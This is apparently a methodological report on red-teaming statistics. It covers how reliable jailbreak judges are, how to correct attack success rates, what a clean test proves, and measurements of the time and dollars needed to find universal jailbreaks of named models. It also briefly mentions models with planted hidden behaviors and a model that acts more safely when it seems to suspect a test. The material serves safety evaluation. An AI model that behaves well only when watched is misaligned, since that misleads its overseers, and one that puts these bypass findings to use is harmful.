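Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four AI judges on 596 responses that people had already labeled. One was a classifier that its developers had trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, and recall is another name for the TPR. The last column follows from Gao's figures:

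| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |

The same 596 responses would produce a success rate between 3% and 53%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions given to the general models, and larger models might do better. The classifier had an advantage because the labeled responses come from a set its developers built to validate it.

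Gao also added harmless text around harmful responses. This changed the general models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, but the classifier's in only 3.4%. Two people checked 80 of the altered responses and agreed on 75. The other five were also harmful, and in two of them the added text had misled one of the two people as well. Expert judgments therefore need checking too, which is a good reason to use two judges.

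The HarmBench classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's study, did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, used one AI judge to pick out the apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, about 22%, were harmful. They then tested four other judges on a set of half harmful and half harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the requests contained no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

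Selection explains part of the difference. People labeled only responses that the first judge had flagged, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The coin-flip result therefore applies to contested responses, where a developer most needs a good judge, and is too pessimistic for a typical set of transcripts.

The same study shows that judge errors can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, a method that generates many responses and keeps the one that looks most harmful appeared to be the strongest attack, but it ranked as the weakest after correction for false positives. Taking a vote among several judges did not reliably fix the problem, because the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

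Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) report an even wider spread in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* One attack had a success rate of 6% with one judge model and 88% with another, although both followed the same instructions. All the judges were small models, and each also guided its own run of the attack, so the responses differed as well as the verdicts.

In their alternative, an AI model reads only the response and writes down the request it seems to answer. Another query produces five decoys, which are similar to the original request but have a different aim. The judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither. The response counts as a success if the judge picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons. This method reduced the 82-point spread to 12 points and almost never counted a refusal as a success. However, it missed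 many real successes, and Davis and colleagues warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe.

### Correcting the measured rate

A developer that knows its judge's error rates can work backwards from the formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

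In the rare-harm example, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to the FPR. If the developer believed the FPR was 0.02, it would estimate a true rate of 2.1%. If it believed the FPR was 0.04, the estimate would fall below zero. Even quite a good judge is therefore of little use for measuring rare harm if its error rates come from somebody else's data.

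Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back missed successes, so it makes the estimate worse when the judge misses most successes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the measured rate was 8% when it should have been 45%, and this correction would lower it further.

No formula helps if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, includes a set of conversations in which the judge reported no defects. The study concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true defect rate unless people independently label some of the conversations.

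The fictional developer should therefore have people check responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Experts can read all 30 campaigns in full. For the 2,304 short attempts, they could read every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. Random selection makes the estimate depend on the human labels rather than the quality of the judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method of this kind with judges that were biased or made the same mistakes as one another. The estimates remained valid when people labeled as few as 5% of the responses, and better judges only reduced the number of human labels needed.

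Corrected figures should appear next to the raw ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, presents the raw estimate as a main result and uses the corrected one to check how much judge error might matter.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates have to be estimates of quantities that are worth comparing, and each has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. In practice, an assessor can check five things:

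| What to check | A comparison that fails |
|---|---|
| Both tests use the same success criterion | One counts a general explanation, the other only a working plan |
| The harmful goals are the same, or come from the same mix | One test consists mostly of deceptive emails |
| Each goal gets the same number of tries, combined in the same way | One try against the best of 392 |
| The attacker has the same resources, and the systems are set up as the claim requires | A claim about two models' refusal training, when only one model has filters |
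| The developer has measured the judge's errors for each system and attack method, and corrected for any difference | A judge that misreads one model's way of refusing |

The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce, which depends on the number of trials.

The right setup depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without safety filters. This would be unfair for comparing refusal training, but it is reasonable for comparing what a motivated attacker faces, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. FAR.AI's leaderboard matches the table more closely, although it compares costs instead of success rates.

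In September 2026 Anthropic compared a rival's model with its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Ordinary judge error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defenses, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence about how Claude would withstand attacks designed for it.

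Small differences need more care, even when a developer compares two versions of its own product. Suppose the fictional assistant's true success rate is 2% before and after an update, and the judge's TPR stays at 0.9. The update makes the assistant refuse in plainer language, so the judge's FPR falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The measured rate then drops from 5.7% to 3.8%, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the update made the assistant safer. To catch this error, experts would have to label a fresh random sample of responses from the new version.

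## Working out what a clean result proves

Suppose that all 30 of the fictional developer's campaigns and all 2,304 of its short attempts end without a confirmed success. How strongly the developer can claim that the assistant is safe depends on how many independent trials it ran and on whether its testers would have found a failure if one existed. Kaur addresses both questions with statistics long used in drug trials.

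### The upper bound when nothing fails

Take a test of *n* prompts, and assume that each has the same chance *p* of producing a harmful success, independently of the others. The chance that one prompt comes out clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

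(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

A clean run on all 520 AdvBench prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the true rate of harmful successes. If the rate were any higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one.

A shortcut called the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the equation reduces to *np* = 3. For 520 prompts, the bound is about 0.58%.

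Drug regulators require this calculation when a trial has not observed a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The article also notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, and the true rate may be far lower.

For the developer's 30 campaigns, the bound is 9.5%. The developer cannot rule out that 9.5% of novices will succeed, though it has no reason to think that they will. If 20 novices tried independently and each had that chance, at least one would succeed 86% of the time.

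### False certification

An assessor can also choose a rate that would be unacceptable and calculate how likely a model with that rate would be to pass the test. Kaur calls such a pass false certification. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance (0.999<sup>520</sup>) of passing a 520-prompt test. The developer would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that probability below 5%, and about 4,600 to bring it below 1%.

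The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a model would pass that set, AdvBench and two much larger ones:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Below 0.1% |
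| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing test sets are therefore large enough to detect common harms. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without giving one. If the harm occurs only once in 10,000 answers, the model would usually pass even 2,100 prompts.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts than bounding a single model's failure rate. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved a 1% failure rate. Using only AdvBench's prompts, the chance is 23%.

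### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The 59% figure is the chance that an unacceptable model passes. It is easily confused with the chance that a model that has passed is unacceptable, which also depends on how likely the model was to be unacceptable before testing. The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is the probability of the result if the model is unacceptable divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If a clean result is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds that the model is unacceptable don't change. If an unacceptable model is a tenth as likely to pass as an acceptable one, a clean result cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were.

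For a clean result on *n* prompts, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *p*<sub>u</sub> is the harm rate of an unacceptable model and *p*<sub>s</sub> that of an acceptable one. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by Λ.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. Suppose an assessor initially considers the two equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability that the model is unacceptable falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

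Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size. For an attack on a hospital, half of an unacceptable rate may also be unacceptable. If an acceptable model would never fail, *p*<sub>s</sub> is zero and the ratio equals the false certification probability. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that probability is 0.59, which is stronger evidence than 0.77 but still weak.

How small the ratio needs to be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is *L* times as bad, release makes sense only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/*L*. A regulator who starts from even odds and sets *L* at 100 needs a ratio of 0.01. With Kaur's halved rates, this takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%. If the developer can run at most 100,000 prompts and the harm is rarer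 than about 1 in 72,000, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits. One bit doubles or halves the odds, two bits change them fourfold, and so on. The table compares a clean run on 520 prompts with a run that produced exactly one harmful answer. The directions follow from Kaur's formula:

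| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | Clean result | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits toward acceptable | 2.77 bits toward acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits toward acceptable | 0.88 bits toward acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits toward acceptable | 0.63 bits toward unacceptable |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits toward acceptable | 0.96 bits toward unacceptable |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits toward acceptable | 1.00 bit toward unacceptable |

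A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. Below that rate, the failure is stronger, and at 0.001% it carries over 250 times as much evidence as a clean result. Above it, the clean result is stronger, as Kaur says, but in the top two rows the failure isn't evidence against the model at all. At a rate of 1%, an unacceptable model would give about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer is mild evidence in the model's favor.

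That reasoning applies only to someone who wants to know a failure rate and can tolerate some failures. If the question is whether the model can give the harmful help at all, one confirmed failure is much stronger evidence than any clean result. If false confirmations happen 1% of the time, the failure has a likelihood ratio of 100. The fictional developer's requirement treats a single confirmed failure as a breach, so for that developer it always outweighs a clean result.

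Confirming a flagged jailbreak is essential, though. In *Agentic Security* (2026), the automatic scorer reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3.

### What counts as one trial

All these formulas require a count of independent trials. Each prompt on a fixed list can be a trial, but a whole campaign is only one, because each message in it depends on the response to the last. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the easiest way to misapply the mathematics in the evaluator's favor. If each of the 30 campaigns contained 100 messages and the developer counted 3,000 trials, its upper bound would drop from 9.5% to 0.1% without further testing.

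Thirty may be too high a count of independent trials. For Kaur, an independent repetition starts from scratch, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. The developer's 15 specialists ran two campaigns each, and each specialist probably overlooked the same things both times. Counting each specialist once gives 15 trials and a bound of 18%. The bound also applies only to the average success rate across 30 different goals. Each goal had just one campaign, which on its own leaves a success rate of up to 95% possible for that goal.

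Even a published count can leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant because users receive responses.

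### Groups of similar prompts

Prompts on a fixed list are often not independent either, because many are paraphrases of one another. If the developer's 2,304 short attempts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect (the survey correction from the section on coverage) reduces them to the equivalent of about 680 independent attempts.

Using 680 in the formula raises the upper bound from 0.13% to 0.44%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, since the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials and the design effect was built for a different purpose. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of prompts its own failure rate. With the same group size and correlation, this model gives a bound of about 0.26%. The two methods give corrections of different sizes, but both show that the uncorrected bound is too low.

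Strong correlation can make most of a test set redundant. The public set JailbreakBench has about 200 distinct behaviors. *SCARCE* (2026) expanded it to about 2,000 with variants and still found it too limited to represent the variety of real use. If a model always treated the variants of a behavior alike, a clean run on all 2,000 would support a bound of 1.5%, not the 0.15% that the rule of three gives for the full count.

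### Positive controls

A clean result is not evidence of safety if the testers could not have found a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for serious side effects when they report seeing none. In red-teaming, assessors can check whether testers are able to find failures by giving them a positive control, a model known to give the harmful help. If the testers can't get that help from the control, their failure to get it from the real product is only weak evidence that the product is safe.

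Success against the control is not enough, because the method also has to separate unacceptable models from acceptable ones. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the share of campaigns that succeed against an unacceptable model and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share that succeed against an acceptable one. Each clean campaign then provides

κ = |log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]| bits.

| Success against an unacceptable model | Success against an acceptable model | Evidence from one clean campaign |
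|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | None |

In the first row, the chance of a clean campaign is 10% for an unacceptable model and 90% for an acceptable one, so one clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. In the last row, the method succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, so a clean result is no evidence that the model is acceptable. The attack success rate is 90% in all three rows, so an assessor cannot use it alone to judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

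Equal rates do occur in practice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes ten attacks on ten models, only some of which had a planted hidden behavior. The researchers collected 100 responses per attack from each model and had an AI judge look for the behavior. For every attack, the rates were indistinguishable between models with the planted behavior and models without it. A misuse test can fail in the same way, although these tests looked for concealed behavior.

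The fictional developer could make a control by disconnecting the output filter in one part of the product, without telling the testers which version they have. The planted weakness should be about as hard to find as the ones the developer fears, since finding an obvious one proves very little. For a similar reason, *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with planted flaws for testing auditors, varies how strongly the models resist revealing them. It also cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. With so few teams, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

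The developer's own control would have the same problem. If testers succeed in nine of ten control campaigns, the 95% interval for *q*<sub>1</sub> runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with *q*<sub>0</sub> still at 10%, each clean campaign provides about 1 bit instead of 3.17.

### Where the argument is weak

Kaur's figures rest on assumed inputs, as the paper acknowledges. The harm rates come from sparse published estimates, and the 90% and 10% are illustrative rather than measured. The exact percentages could therefore be wrong for any real model. The broad conclusion that current benchmarks are adequate for harm rates of 1% but inadequate for 0.01% is much more reliable, because it would hold even with large errors in the inputs.

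The success rate against an acceptable model is especially hard to estimate, because the developer would first need a model that it knew to be acceptable. A version that refused every security request would not work, because any apparent success against it would be the judge's mistake. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*<sub>0</sub>, which understates the evidence. This matters less for the fictional developer, whose requirement allows an acceptable version almost no failures. Lowering *q*<sub>0</sub> from 10% to zero would raise the evidence per campaign only from 3.17 to 3.32 bits.

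A more serious objection is that the trials may not be independent, because the testers have read the same papers and may share a blind spot. Adding up 30 clean campaigns at 3.17 bits each gives 95 bits, enough to overcome odds of trillions to one, but that total is only credible if the campaigns are independent. If there is a 1% chance that an unacceptable version's weakness lies where none of the testers would look, such a version passes at least 1% of the time, however many campaigns they run, and the evidence can never exceed 6.6 bits. After the first few campaigns, the developer would gain more from a different kind of tester than from more campaigns by similar testers.

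Like the Good-Turing estimate, the formulas suit accidents better than attacks. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would improve reliability less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. An ordinary user can ignore the 5,000-year faults, but an attacker may look for one and then use it every day. Zhao therefore says that reliability claims do not replace separate security arguments.

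A clean result may also fail to carry over from test prompts to real use. OpenAI tested four successive GPT-5 models for extremist content on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and each model had a failure rate of 0%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the four models' rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The tests did not detect the almost 18-fold increase between the first and second models.

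The same team also shows how to allow for imperfect detection when planning a test. Before looking at a sample of about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's real use, the researchers set a rule for interpreting a failure to find any new type of misbehavior. They assumed that their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. The audit found none, which let them rule out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower, but that limit would hold only if the audit could catch a type that appeared just once. The researchers' assumption is also untested for most kinds of misbehavior, because they had only one past example to check the audit against.

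A clean result proves even less if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would with a real attacker. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for such effects as mixed.

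### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Kaur's limits apply to tests that record only whether each trial failed. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times in 100 will usually look clean after one trial, yet it is far more dangerous than one the model always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a test has not yet produced.

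One way to forecast a model's behavior over more queries than were tested is to estimate each test query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behavior, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, the most dangerous query's score, −ln(−ln *p*), should often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. When it does, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies that query's −ln *p* by the same factor.

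Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries typically succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The value of −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 queries, so the most dangerous of those should succeed about 2% of the time. A developer could make this forecast without seeing a harmful answer in an ordinary test, provided it could estimate the small probabilities.

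Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers false reassurance. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

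Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer was too expensive. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular products handle billions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, removed the need for a stand-in sentence. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but most outside testers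 lack. They tested the method on small open-weight models, one message at a time.

They also sent each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 10,000 times to each of five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% on a single try to 74%. Part of this increase may be judge error, since even a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 answers, independently, would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Innocent rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is more troubling for anyone relying on a list of prompts that produced no harmful answers.

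Other methods concentrate testing where failures are likely, then correct for that in the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that rare errors on math problems came disproportionately from a small set of inputs, and used this to estimate error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% precisely. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary automated red-teaming finds severe failures but does not measure how common they are. Their method estimates this through increasing levels of severity. If a tenth of prompts pass the first level, a tenth of similar prompts beyond that level pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability of a prompt passing the third is 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals. But they tested it on overlong and repetitive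 answers rather than misuse, and caution that the probabilities are not estimates for real use.

These methods weaken Kaur's conclusion that feasible tests cannot provide useful evidence about very rare harms, because they get more information from each query than a yes or no. Kaur allows for this possibility and says the most important open question for the argument is how adaptive methods behave at low harm rates. The newer methods have not yet been shown to work against people who study the safeguards and change their approach. The fictional developer could use them on its 2,304 short attempts by repeating each prompt many times and extrapolating from the ten most dangerous. The 30 campaigns have no fixed set of queries to extrapolate from, so without a positive control the best bound the developer can claim for them is 9.5%, or 18% if only the testers count as independent.

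## Measuring how much effort it takes to get past safeguards

Besides reporting whether or how often they got past a system's safeguards, testers report how much time or money it took. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so knowing that experts like its staff can succeed does not distinguish a system that takes ten minutes to jailbreak from one that takes a week. A success rate on fixed prompts may not distinguish them either, because well-defended systems often score close to zero.

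### Defining the measure

"Ten hours to a bypass" is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports:

- **Whose time it was.** An expert's ten hours might be a novice's several months.
- **What the testers knew at the start.** Those who already have a working method from another product need less time than those who start from nothing.
- **Which requests the bypass had to work on.** One harmful answer costs much less than a universal jailbreak, and some subjects have stronger safeguards than others.
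- **Whether the figure is for discovery or reuse.** Discovery is finding a method that works. Reuse is applying a method that somebody else has found, which may take minutes.

The developer also has to decide how to count failed campaigns. Suppose three of ten campaigns against the fictional assistant succeed, after 5, 10 and 15 hours, and the other seven stop at the 40-hour limit. The testers worked 310 hours in all for three bypasses, or about 103 hours each. For an attacker who does not know in advance which campaign will work, this is a fairer figure than the 10-hour average for the successful campaigns.

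If every campaign fails, the developer can only report a lower limit on the effort needed to get past the safeguards. For example, if 30 failed campaigns took 1,200 hours in total and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three gives an average time to a bypass of at least 400 hours, with 95% confidence. Even with an average of 400 hours, about one campaign in ten would succeed within 40 hours. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because testers learn as they go and eventually run out of ideas.

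### The UK institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute timed how long its experts took to find universal jailbreaks that would extract help with biological misuse from two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

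The tester used an already public weakness on the first system, but the second required a new jailbreak. The 40-fold rise therefore compares the time needed to reuse a known attack with the time needed to develop a new one. It still shows progress, since the public methods the testers knew were no longer enough, but it does not show that developing a new jailbreak became 40 times harder. It also covers only two systems. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

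Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" and gives two further comparisons:

| What differs | Quicker to bypass | Slower to bypass |
|---|---|---|
| The subject of the requests, on one model | Other harmful subjects: about 10 minutes | Biological misuse: about 5 hours |
| The company, for recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

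A developer can therefore publish an accurate figure for biological misuse that gives readers almost no information about the rest of its product. Safeguards also have gaps within a single subject. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Open-weight models are much easier to misuse than closed ones. People can run them without filters and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers. The summary published with Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

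More capable models are not necessarily harder to get past. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the improvement mostly to the work companies put into their safeguards.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final fix. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting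 for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours, apparently for the same test.

The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 is poor evidence that safeguards got worse, because the earlier figure was for biological misuse, usually the best-defended subject, and the later one was for cyberattacks. The testers had changed too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The time needed to get past safeguards therefore depends on both attackers and defenders, and it could stay the same for years while both improved. Testers could separate the two effects by trying their current methods on an old system, if the company still runs it with its original safeguards.

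### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, measures effort in dollars. Its team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The team tried all 1,500 attacks on flagship models from four companies. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

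| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. An attacker who knows which methods tend to work would therefore usually need far fewer attempts than the random search did.

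Newer models were not always better defended. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The paper does not support this, since neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological threats on that model.

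The $58 is an average: what the team spent on queries to Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. It leaves out the staff's time and the cost of building the toolkit. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success. Their estimate is roughly

price per query × number of attacks tried × queries per attack.

The number of attacks tried includes a correction for near-duplicates, because 60 versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than 60 different ideas. The attacker in this calculation also runs about a hundred queries on a promising attack to confirm that it is reliable. For cyber threats on Grok 4.5, the choice of method changes the price almost 40-fold:

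| Method of calculation | Cost for Grok 4.5, cyber |
|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Search for one jailbreak, with a quick check before full confirmation | $206 |
| Search for one jailbreak, with full confirmation of every attack | $954 |

The four models ranked in the same order when the team varied its assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. Assessors should ask how any given price was calculated.

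The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models comes from the rule of three. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it with the same kind of search would cost at least that much on average. An attacker who was lucky or had a better method could spend less.

Errors by the automated judges also affected the counts. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the judges missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low. The problem seems less serious for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because people who checked 200 responses from earlier versions found no successes the judges had missed.

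### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet the standard, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, and its model must not reliably give operational help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty under any known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defenses that other developers have already described publicly and use in their products, so a developer whose model fails cannot argue that adequate defenses do not exist.

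Passing the standard means much less, because its first version covers only attacks that the tester fixes in advance. It leaves out methods that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues consider these methods particularly effective against the strongest systems but too expensive to run at this scale. They state that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. The second use seems safer, since a buyer may take a pass as proof that a model is safe. Developers can also train their models against the specific attacks on a public list. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard, and including unpublished attack families would help keep it meaningful. The standard compares safeguards with current industry practice, so it cannot establish whether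 that practice is enough to stop a particular attacker.

### Results for newer models

All four companies have released models since FAR.AI's test or have announced them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the newest. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and uses the attacks it collects to test models. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the "chance of a break within one attempt", where the attack may take one message or several:

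| Model, with date of report | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average to succeed once at a 1.4% success rate, and about 16 at 6.2%. Real attempts are not independent, and a single success is far less useful than a universal jailbreak. The percentages are good for comparing models on the same test, but nobody should convert them into hours or dollars.

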